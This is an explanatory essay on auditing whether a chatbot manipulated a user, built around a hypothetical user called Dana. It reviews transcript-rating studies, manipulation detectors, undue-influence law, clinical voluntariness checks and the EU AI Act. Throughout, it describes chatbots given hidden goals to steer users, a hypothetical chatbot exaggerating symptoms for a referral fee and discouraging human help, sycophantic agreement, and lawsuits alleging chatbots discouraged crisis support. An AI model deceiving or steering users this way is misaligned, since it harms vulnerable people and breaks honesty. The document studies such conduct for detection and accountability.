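Evidence like Dana's text to her sister is rare, but anyone who talks to a chatbot leaves a record of the conversation. Dana's covers three weeks, with a time on every message. An auditor might look in it for an attempt to manipulate her, such as a message in version 2 that calls mild symptoms severe. The auditor might also look for a change in Dana, who might write "I'm just tired" in the first week and "I think I'm really ill" in the third. A third kind of evidence would link the two, such as a message in which she says she booked because of what the chatbot told her.

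An attempt to influence Dana is the easiest to find, because it appears in the chatbot's messages whether or not she paid attention to it. A change in her thinking is visible only if she wrote down what she thought both before and after. The link between the two is the hardest to establish, because one message can come before another without causing it, and even if Dana wrote why she booked, she may have been wrong.

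### Rating the messages

Three weeks of nightly chats is too much conversation to judge by impression, so researchers turn transcripts into ratings. They define cues, have people or a language model look for them in each message or conversation, and check the ratings against other evidence.

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) shows how specific the cues can be. One test checks whether chatbots leave important decisions to the user. A language model wrote 500 messages in which someone asks the chatbot to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer, and gives a reason, such as stress, for not deciding alone. Another model scores each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. In a companion test, where a student wants help working through a problem, a chatbot loses seven points for giving away the whole solution and four for not asking guiding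 questions.

The marks hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or shuffled the list of faults. Agreement was about 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model marks consistently, but it could still be wrong, for example by always mistaking kindness for flattery. Checking whether the marks are right requires comparing them with careful human judgments.

People who read the same conversation often disagree about how manipulative the AI was. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators rated the AI's manipulativeness in 17 conversations on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating only 35% of the time, though their agreement was 0.61 on a measure that allows for near misses. They agreed more often, 76% of the time, on whether the AI was pursuing a hidden goal.

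Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, also had trouble labelling conversations consistently. When two of them labelled 100 chatbot replies, their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model given the same task agreed with them at 0.11 or less, which is close to chance, so they stopped using it for labelling.

Coders agree more easily about manipulation in a conversation record when the cues are clear-cut. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), two coders agreed 91% of the time on whether a reply contained a manipulative pattern. But the coders were the study's lead authors, and the chatbot had instructions to produce five particular patterns, such as claiming to remember the smell of bread. These are easier to spot than a gradual effort to turn someone against therapists.

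For Dana, "calls a symptom severe when nothing she wrote supports it" is a better cue than "sounds manipulative", because two people reading the same message would probably agree on whether it applies. The choice of cues depends on the auditor's view of what counts as manipulation. The raters shouldn't know what Dana decided, because a remark about waiting lists looks more sinister to someone who knows she never saw a therapist.

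### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Anthropic researchers and their colleagues had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

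In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her false ideas about how well she suits other roles. She might start to care more about job titles than about the creative work she actually values. Or Claude might write a cover letter that stresses qualifications she isn't sure she has, and she might send it unchanged.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort the person's beliefs, values or actions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. A larger model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted action, asking "should I send this now?" is an example of mild potential, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life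 is severe.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for distorted values, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were higher for personal topics, with moderate or severe potential of at least one type in about 5% of conversations on healthcare and wellness, where Dana's would belong, and about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

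More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The smaller model wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or showed warning signs such as dependence on the AI.

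In the conversations that raised concern about users' beliefs, Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what the user already thought than to make things up, which it rarely did. Users also asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude goes along with it, which is quite different from the usual picture of a manipulator and a victim.

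An auditor should therefore check what the person asked for. If Dana writes "just tell me whether to see someone" and the honest chatbot says yes, she got what she asked for. In version 2 she may have used the same words, but she didn't ask for a lie. In version 3 the auditor would also have to consider why she asks, because the first two weeks may have led her to ask for direction in the third.

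The conversations with the heaviest dependence resemble version 3 in some ways. Users dismissed other kinds of help, with one saying that therapy "never fixed it for six years", and some avoided other people even though Claude recommended turning to them. A transcript is good evidence of whether the chatbot encouraged Dana to ring a friend and she refused, or the chatbot discouraged her from doing so.

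The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had apparently taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets an action may not return to the same conversation to say so.

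### What a thumbs-up is worth

If Dana rated any of the replies she received, her ratings might show an auditor whether she was content. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, but it was below average when they appeared to have acted on distorted value judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their values.

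The ratings come from different conversations, and nobody rated the same one twice, so they don't show that people changed their minds once they saw the results. The researchers often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, so low ratings for those conversations are to be expected. The exception for false beliefs is more informative, because someone who still believes what the chatbot told her has no reason to complain. In version 2, Dana would probably have given the lie about her symptoms a thumbs-up on the night she booked.

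### Estimating a change in belief

Shen and colleagues directly tested how much a reader can infer from a transcript. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, or a remark, such as "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to." Each person then discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Depending on the group, the AI had a harmful hidden goal, a helpful one or none. People rated their agreement with a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average change, up or down, was 15.7 points.

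The researchers first tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a simple rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of only 0.14. This fits the earlier evidence that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict whether a chatbot will succeed.

They then gave four language models each transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average.

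That is less impressive when compared with simply guessing that nobody would change. This guess would have been off by 15.7 points on average, the average amount people moved. The other three models were off by between 15.6 and 16.6 points, so they did little or no better. The models predicted somewhat who moved up and who moved down, but they predicted poorly how far. Adding people's age, personality and values to the models' input made little difference.

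Dana's case would be harder. These models had each person's starting rating and the belief to look at, and everything happened in one sitting. The starting rating may account for some of their success, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

Even a perfect estimate of the change wouldn't show what caused it. The researchers assigned the AI's goal at random, so they could tell that a harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief, but a single conversation allows no such comparison.

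### Tracing where an idea came from

An auditor can also trace each part of Dana's plan to the message where it first appeared. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a program that does this for people working with an AI. CoTrace represents a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each small enough to check separately. Dana's outcome might be to see a therapist, and her requirements might include evening appointments and a clinic near her flat.

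CoTrace splits every message into actions and uses a language model to classify each action as proposing something or carrying something out. It then scores how much each action influenced each requirement. A speaker's contribution to shaping a requirement is the sum of the scores for that speaker's proposing actions. CoTrace also counts indirect influence, such as when the AI asks a question or shows a draft and the user responds with a new requirement.

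The researchers applied it to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did between 11% and 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. It seldom set the overall goal but contributed more of the specific requirements. In version 2, the chatbot may likewise have added the clinic to a goal Dana already had.

An AI may supply a large share of the requirements because the user was vague, so a large share isn't a sign of manipulation. In simulations, the AI's share rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints about what they wanted. Someone who types that she can't go on like this is also being vague, and even an honest chatbot would have to fill in the details.

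Ten people planned trips with an AI and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations. Nine noticed something new, and one remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Their view of who had done the work changed most, with ratings of their own contribution falling by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their views of who had shaped the goals shifted in both directions, and on average they gave the AI slightly less credit than before. They had just seen CoTrace's scores, which may have influenced their ratings.

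People can also read the same analysis and disagree about what it implies. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to review how students had used AI for an assignment. The reviewers identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student's work a score of 0 and the other left the same work at 100. Similarly, two auditors could agree that the chatbot first named the clinic and still disagree about whether the choice was Dana's.

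Being the first to mention something is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a conversation record can leave out what the person already knew. Dana may have walked past the clinic every day for a year without ever typing its name. Researchers who checked samples by hand found CoTrace over 90% accurate, but they were reading the same conversations, so they couldn't have known what Dana had seen either.

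### Warnings during the conversation

Some tools examine a conversation as it happens, when a warning could still affect the decision. AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a language model detects a manipulative pattern. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to steer them in ten of its 28 replies, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative.

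People without the dog went along with the steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who got warnings they could dismiss. Half of the people without the dog chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. People who had to write a response to each warning went along with the steering 63.0% of the time, which wasn't reliably different from either of the other two groups.

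The warnings people could dismiss had no detectable effect on whether they noticed the manipulation. Everyone could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a steered one. People who got these warnings didn't flag reliably more steered messages, or report more manipulation afterwards, than people who got no warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a small difference. It also measured only decisions that the chatbot had steered, so people may have become just as reluctant to follow its good advice.

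People didn't always resist the patterns they noticed, either. They flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more often than any other pattern, 14% of the time, but still went along with 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims.

DISARM labels manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words, and explains which hidden goal they may serve. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw only the chat moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who also had DISARM. The DISARM group also thought the advice was more biased and trusted the AI's intentions less.

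In this experiment, noticing and resisting were weakly associated. DISARM lowered people's opinion of the AI more than it lowered their intention to act on its advice. About 40% of the messages people wrote showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. People who more often went along with the AI tended to change their beliefs more, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

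DISARM's labels came from the manipulative AI, which had to record its tactic and hidden goal before writing each reply. The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings can do, but not how to produce them for a chatbot that doesn't disclose its tactics and goals.

Both experiments give an auditor reason not to infer much from Dana's replies. She may have ignored the advice without ever objecting to it, or followed it despite complaining about being pushed.

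### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a detector catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others (these figures are invented). If it flags Dana's conversation with a chatbot, the chance that the chatbot manipulated her also depends on how common manipulation is among the conversations the detector checks.

| Out of 100,000 conversations | If 1 in 1,000 is manipulative | If 1 in 10 is manipulative |
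|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.6% | 64% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the first column has so many ordinary conversations that the 5% the detector wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases.

An auditor usually has evidence besides the detector's result. If the referral contract in version 2 already makes manipulation as likely as not, a flag raises the probability to 94%. A second detector would also help, but only if it makes different mistakes, so running the same one twice would add very little. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, flags from both would raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 20%.

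Longer records also make false alarms more likely. If the detector checks each of Dana's 21 evenings separately and its mistakes are unrelated, an honest chatbot has about a two in three chance of being flagged at least once. The auditor should decide beforehand how many flags would count as a pattern.

Real detectors can perform worse than the invented one. In the group that could dismiss warnings, AI Watchdog caught about 87% of the steered replies but also flagged about 23% of the others. About a third of its alarms were false, even though more than a third of the replies were steered. At the same error rates, if only 1 reply in 1,000 were manipulative, about 1 alarm in 260 would be right.

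The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the lowest rates in *Who's in Charge?*. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes alone would have produced roughly the reported rate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

### What the record leaves out

*Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a user from one to the next. This matters most in version 3, where an auditor would have to read all three weeks together and ask whether Dana had also been talking to another chatbot. The records will also lack anything that happened offline and that Dana never mentioned, such as an appointment booked by phone.

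Raters can also easily overlook what the chatbot left out. They will find every remark about waiting lists but may not notice that the chatbot never mentioned therapists who could see Dana next week. An early version of DISARM addressed this by showing users how an assistant without the hidden goal might have replied. An auditor could similarly give Dana's messages to an honest chatbot and list what it brings up that hers didn't. This works best for the first few messages, because Dana's later ones would have been different if she had been talking to the honest chatbot.

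Some of the record may be gone before an audit begins. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so researchers studying changes over a year had to use conversations that users had rated. If Dana thinks she may want an audit later, she should save her own copy.

Monitoring conversations also raises privacy concerns. A monitor like the one Poonsiriwong and colleagues built has to read every message, and they cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with the steering, and they warn that a monitor could identify which users are easiest to steer. They argue that it should therefore run on the user's own device, although their prototype didn't.

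The Anthropic researchers protected users' privacy by having models summarise groups of similar conversations, so that nobody had to read an individual's messages. That is a sensible way to study a million people, but Dana can't learn anything about her own case from it. Someone would have to read her messages, with her consent. She could share only the messages about therapy and keep the rest private, but in version 3 the evidence may be in the other messages. The full record will also contain whatever she told the chatbot about her sister, who hasn't agreed to let anyone read it.

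## How courts and clinicians judge decisions made under influence

English judges have ruled for more than two centuries on whether a person's consent was really her own, and doctors must judge the same thing whenever a patient agrees to treatment. Because neither can observe a person's thoughts directly, they rely on things an outsider can check, such as whom the person trusted and how odd the result is. Judges also have rules about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

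### Undue influence in English law

A court can set aside a contract or a gift if someone obtained it through undue influence. The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually called *Etridge (No 2)*. In seven of its eight appeals, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts. When the bank tried to take the home, she argued that he had obtained her signature through undue influence.

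Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, started with Lord Eldon's 1807 question of how the person formed the intention she acted on. The transaction can't stand if someone produced that intention by unacceptable means, and the means are unacceptable when it would be unfair to treat her consent as an expression of free will. He thought a more precise definition was impossible because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

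Undue influence takes two broad forms. Lawyers call overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, actual undue influence. The other form arises when one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. He may not need to press her at all, since someone who trusts him with her affairs may agree to whatever he suggests. Such cases leave little direct evidence, so judges allow an indirect route, known as presumed undue influence:

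1. The claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had some ascendancy over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.
3. The judge may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it.
4. He tries to rebut the inference, for example by showing that she had independent advice.

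In a few relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, judges presume that one party had influence over the other, and nobody can dispute it. The claimant still has to show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Otherwise, Lord Nicholls said, judges would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent and every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fees. The worse the deal is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation has to be.

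He illustrated the route with a nineteenth-century case in which an impoverished father got his children to put up their future inheritance as security for his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them. But the children were still partly under his control and knew nothing about business, so it was up to the father to explain the arrangement. He never came to court, and the children won.

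### What independent advice can do

Outside advice normally helps a person understand what she is agreeing to, but she may understand it fully and still be acting under someone's influence. Judges therefore treat advice only as evidence and ask whether it freed her from that influence.

In *Etridge*, the Lords set out what a bank should do when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. Unless the bank explains the risks to her itself, it should get written confirmation that a solicitor has done so. The solicitor should meet her face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home. He should tell her that the choice is hers and check whether she wants to go ahead. He doesn't have to approve of her decision, and should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

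The Court of Appeal had said that the solicitor must satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence. Lord Nicholls rejected this for ordinary cases. He said that many wives would be outraged by the necessary questions and that solicitors usually lack the information to decide whether there was improper influence, so the inquiry would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. The steps he required instead make undue influence less likely but aren't meant to detect it.

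This is discouraging for anyone who wants to audit decisions routinely, but part of his reasoning was that nobody can investigate what a husband and wife say to each other at home. Dana's chatbot kept a record of every message, so an investigator would have much more evidence than the solicitor did, though the questions would still be intrusive.

Independent advice can also be a formality. Lawyers for the wives called the system a charade because solicitors often gave perfunctory advice and everyone knew it. The Lords responded by setting out the minimum the advice must cover. Mainly to save money, they still allowed the husband's solicitor to advise the wife if the solicitor saw no conflict of interest.

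The UK Supreme Court confirmed and extended these rules in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had taken out a joint mortgage of £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of it would pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that her partner had unduly influenced her, but the lower courts held that the bank hadn't needed to take precautions because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank must take the *Etridge* steps whenever the transaction, on its face, uses more than a trivial part of the loan to pay one partner's debts.

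A similar rule might suit AI referrals. It is hard to establish whether a chatbot manipulated someone, but a contract usually shows whether the chatbot's maker earns money from the recommendation. A regulator could require any company paid for a recommendation to disclose the payment and point the user to an unpaid source of advice, without first finding wrongdoing.

### Applying the doctrine to a chatbot

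*Etridge* is about people and banks, so it applies to Dana only by analogy. She would have to bring the claim against the company, and the court would have to treat the chatbot's messages as the company's conduct. The court would also need something to set aside, such as her contract with the clinic in version 2 or a paid subscription in version 3. If she had only decided not to call a therapist, there would be nothing to set aside.

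Dana would first have to show a relationship of trust. Lord Nicholls said that nobody can list all the relationships that qualify, and that the principle also covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A bank and its customer don't normally have such a relationship, and neither, presumably, do a chatbot and someone who uses it to convert recipes. Dana has a better case by her third week, when she is asking the chatbot every night what to do about her health. Unlike most claimants, she could prove her trust with her own messages. If the chatbot counted as her medical adviser, she could skip this step, but a court would probably hesitate to classify a general-purpose product that way, particularly if the company tells users not to treat it as a doctor.

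The second step is harder to meet because a decision to seek help seldom calls for explanation. A woman who sleeps badly and feels low has an obvious reason to book a therapist at the usual price. That reason explains her booking in version 1. It also explains her booking in version 2, unless the clinic charges twice the local rate or has sold her forty sessions in advance. The inference would therefore probably not arise, even though the chatbot lied to her.

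Dana could still win without it. Lord Nicholls noted that a claimant can prove abuse of trust even when the transaction wouldn't have called for explanation, and that she doesn't have to show it was bad for her. Dana could use the exaggerated messages and the referral contract to try to prove directly that the company put its own interests ahead of hers. A claim that the company misrepresented her symptoms might be simpler.

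In version 3, a court might want to know why she went from looking up therapists to paying every month for the product that talked her out of it. Practitioners who screen elderly people for undue influence watch for someone telling the person that nobody else cares about them, and the chatbot's remarks about tired friends come close to that. But the company could answer that she has ordinary motives for subscribing, since she enjoys the conversations and the subscription is cheap.

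The burden of proof would start with Dana. If she completed both steps, the company would have to produce evidence, which seems fair because it has the training records and the contracts. A company that had deleted the conversations could end up like the father who never came to court. It would also struggle to show that she had independent advice. Her own doctor would be independent, but the therapist at the paying clinic or another chatbot from the same company would not.

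### How clinicians check that a choice is voluntary

A patient's consent to treatment is valid only if she has enough information, is capable of deciding, and decides voluntarily. Braun, Henking and colleagues (2026), in *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz*, examine the third requirement in requests for assisted suicide, where a mistake is especially serious. They point out that voluntariness comes in degrees, but a doctor must eventually accept or refuse the request, and ethicists disagree about how voluntary a request must be.

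Research on pressure in psychiatric treatment describes four kinds of influence to look for. The first is a threat, in which someone says they will leave the patient worse off than she is entitled to be. The second is an offer, which would make her better off, but even mentioning an option can come across as a hint to take it. The third works through the relationship, as when relatives say how disappointed they would be. The fourth is persuasion by arguments that are rational or merely seem so, including one-sided accounts of the benefits and remarks about what most patients choose. People can exert any of these pressures unintentionally, so how the patient experienced the conversation also matters.

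A chatbot has little to threaten Dana with, but it can easily do the other three. The guilt trip in version 3 uses the relationship, and the talk of waiting lists is a one-sided argument.

Clinicians commonly test for influence by seeing the patient alone, asking for her reasons, and asking again later. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the last two checks a legal basis in a 2020 ruling, summarised by Braun and colleagues. Under the ruling, the person must have weighed the options realistically and in line with how she sees herself. Her decision must also have some permanence and inner firmness, and must not rest on deception or improper pressure.

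Assisted-dying laws make such checks a formal procedure. Under New Zealand's *End of Life Choice Act 2019*, a second, independent practitioner assesses the person, and a review committee examines the report of each death afterwards (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2024). The legal database NZLII lists section 24 under the heading "No further action to be taken if pressure suspected", so a doctor doesn't have to prove pressure before stopping. The New Zealand Parliament's *End of Life Choice Amendment Bill* (2025) would require practitioners to take reasonable steps to ensure that the person is expressing their wish free from pressure.

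In the Australian state of Victoria, a patient seeking assisted dying must make at least three formal requests, involve two senior doctors and get approval from the state health department, according to *Too much safety*. Victoria's 2017 law also barred doctors from being the first to raise the subject. It would be a mistake to bar chatbots from being the first to suggest therapy, because many people who need a therapist won't mention one until somebody else does.

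Stopping a decision on suspicion of influence makes sense when the decision is irreversible. It would be a bad rule for Dana's appointment, because she can cancel it and a delay could leave her without treatment she needs.

The three checks would also need adapting. A doctor can send a husband out of the room, but Dana may have rehearsed the appointment with the chatbot the night before, so the doctor should ask what it has told her. Asking for her reasons would help in version 2 if she repeats the false description of her symptoms, because the doctor can correct it. Asking again a week later would catch a booking made in a panic at three in the morning. In version 3 it would show very little unless Dana stopped using the chatbot for that week, because she would otherwise keep talking to it and come back with the same answer.

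A voluntariness test may also not cover software at all. The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, which would have legalised assisted dying in England and Wales, required that the patient had not been under pressure "by any other person". One proposed amendment would have deleted those words so that pressure from institutions or circumstances also counted. Without that change, a doctor who learned that a chatbot had encouraged a patient to seek an assisted death might have had to work out whether a person was behind it. The bill did not become law because it ran out of time in April 2026, according to a debate in Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026).

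### How reliably assessors detect pressure

Nobody seems to know how often these checks miss a case. Braun and colleagues found hardly any empirical research on whether requests for assisted suicide are voluntary, so they had to rely on hypothetical examples and studies from other areas of medicine. The review *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* calls assessing coercion "very challenging".

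Some doctors are more confident that they can detect coercion. Humanists UK's *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025) reports that two American doctors told MPs they had never seen a case. One of them, who directs aid-in-dying services in California, said that he gets the family out of the room and digs into the patient's concerns, and that people "are just not that good as actors". Humanists UK supports assisted dying and welcomed this evidence. But a doctor who had missed every case could also honestly say they had never seen one.

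The University of Strathclyde's *‘Too difficult’ or just too dangerous*, which opposes assisted dying laws, argues that Scotland has a hidden population of abuse victims, some of whom are or will become terminally ill. It accepts that training can help detect abuse, but at considerable cost. In Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Sandhurst pointed out that a doctor assessing someone online is unlikely to know who else is in the room.

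When asked in November 2025 whether the government would assess how accurately doctors detect coercion, a health minister replied that the assisted dying bill wasn't a government bill and that guidance would follow if it passed (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*). Without error rates, nobody can calculate how much confidence to place in a doctor's finding of no coercion. These doctors are also looking for pressure from relatives, which is more familiar to them than influence from a chatbot. A chatbot's influence may also leave Dana feeling well looked after.

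### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An authority must show that a company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it, which is easy for a commercial chatbot. It must also establish four other elements.

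The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether or not a human intended this. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation raises its ratings in training, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A technique can also count if the person notices it but can't resist it. A chatbot that gets facts wrong by accident may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and added safeguards, but the Commission is stricter about systems meant for sensitive areas such as health.

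The technique must **appreciably reduce the person's ability to make an informed decision**. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting one's behaviour. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and version 1 should count as lawful persuasion because the chatbot gives accurate information and hides nothing.

The law requires **a decision the person would not otherwise have taken**. This counterfactual condition makes the difference test part of the law's text. The guidelines use two baselines for it. One passage compares the person's behaviour with what she would have done without the manipulative technique, and another mentions what would have happened without any interaction with the AI. The first fits the ban better, since the ban concerns the technique and not chatbots in general.

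The Commission also makes the condition much easier to meet than its wording suggests. Following EU consumer law, it says the effect need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that the system is likely to have it or capable of having it. Authorities should normally consider the average member of the group the system affects. They can consider a particular individual when, for example, the manipulation is so personalised that the average is uninformative. An authority could therefore rely on experiments with other users and might never have to decide what Dana would have done.

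The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant physical, psychological or financial harm**. Severity, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability all matter, and harm can build up over time. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour, and a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise.

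| Element | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive, since the chatbot exaggerated her symptoms | Arguably manipulative, if training taught it to keep her talking |
| Impaired ability to decide | Likely, since she was wrong about her symptoms and didn't know about the fee | Arguable, since each remark may be true but the overall picture is one-sided |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Plausible for the choice of clinic, less clear for seeking therapy at all | Hard to show for Dana, easier for users in general |
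| Significant harm | Doubtful if the therapist is good and the price is fair | Possible if she becomes dependent or her illness gets worse |

The company probably escapes the ban in version 2 because of the last element, although the lie is the clearest wrong in any of the versions. Other laws may still apply, including the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but the Commission says that loneliness isn't such a situation. So version 3 would normally have to fall under Article 5(1)(a), unless Dana belonged to one of the protected groups.

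### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office enforces the ban when the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying model, and when a system is built into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so heavy.

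Some countries were slow to prepare, and in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In May, the European Commission acknowledged in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that there was little practical experience with the bans. It thought the bans might already cover the most harmful self-help chatbots, and promised to monitor these chatbots and AI companions closely. There appears to be no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) as of early December 2026, so nobody knows how much proof an authority will demand for the counterfactual condition.

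If Dana lived in the EU, she could complain to the responsible authority, which could fine the company and make it change the chatbot. Her contract with the clinic would be a matter for a court.

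## One decision examined from start to finish

Suppose Dana asks for an audit six weeks after her first conversation with the chatbot. A psychologist with no ties to the company or to any clinic agrees to do it. His findings are invented, like Dana. He works in a fixed order:

1. State which decision is in question and what to compare it with.
2. Secure the record.
3. Classify the chatbot's influence.
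4. Estimate from group data whether it made a difference.
5. Get Dana's reasons, away from the chatbot.
6. Tell her what the audit found.
7. Ask her again after an interval.

Step 5 can begin before the company's documents arrive. A colleague who knows nothing about the referral fee can interview Dana on the first day and hold back the notes until the psychologist has finished step 4.

### The decision and the record

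In version 1, the decision is whether to see a therapist, and the baseline is a chatbot that gives the same information but recommends nothing. Version 2 contains two decisions, whether to see a therapist and whether to choose this clinic. The baseline for both is the version 2 chatbot without the lie or the paid promotion.

In version 3, Dana decided to keep talking to the chatbot instead of a person. An ordinary chatbot would be a poor baseline for judging this decision, because ordinary chatbots also stop suggesting human help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help. All 17 chatbots suggested outside help at first, but eight stopped after a single refusal in at least half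 of their conversations. Those that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support.

If the psychologist compared Dana's chatbot with products like these, the company might look blameless only because its competitors do the same. He instead compares it with a chatbot that answers accurately, asks what is keeping her from seeing someone, and accepts her answer. This stricter baseline is partly a judgment about how a chatbot should treat her, and an examiner who expected less would reach a milder result.

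Dana's conversations total about 900 messages, which he can read in an afternoon. Other records are far longer. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication before she died. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death*, the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot. At ten seconds a message, reading them all would take 750 hours, so somebody has to choose which ones to read.

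That choice can determine the result. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. In March 2024, according to her mother's lawyers, ChatGPT encouraged her to call a helpline, consider therapy and reach out to someone she trusted. They allege that a later model agreed with her when she didn't want to call a crisis line, and told her that such lines could "feel downright dangerous". An auditor who sampled only the first months would find a chatbot that behaved well. OpenAI has raised the same problem as a defendant. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025, it confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they lacked the "full context" (Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his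 'suicide coach'* (2025)).

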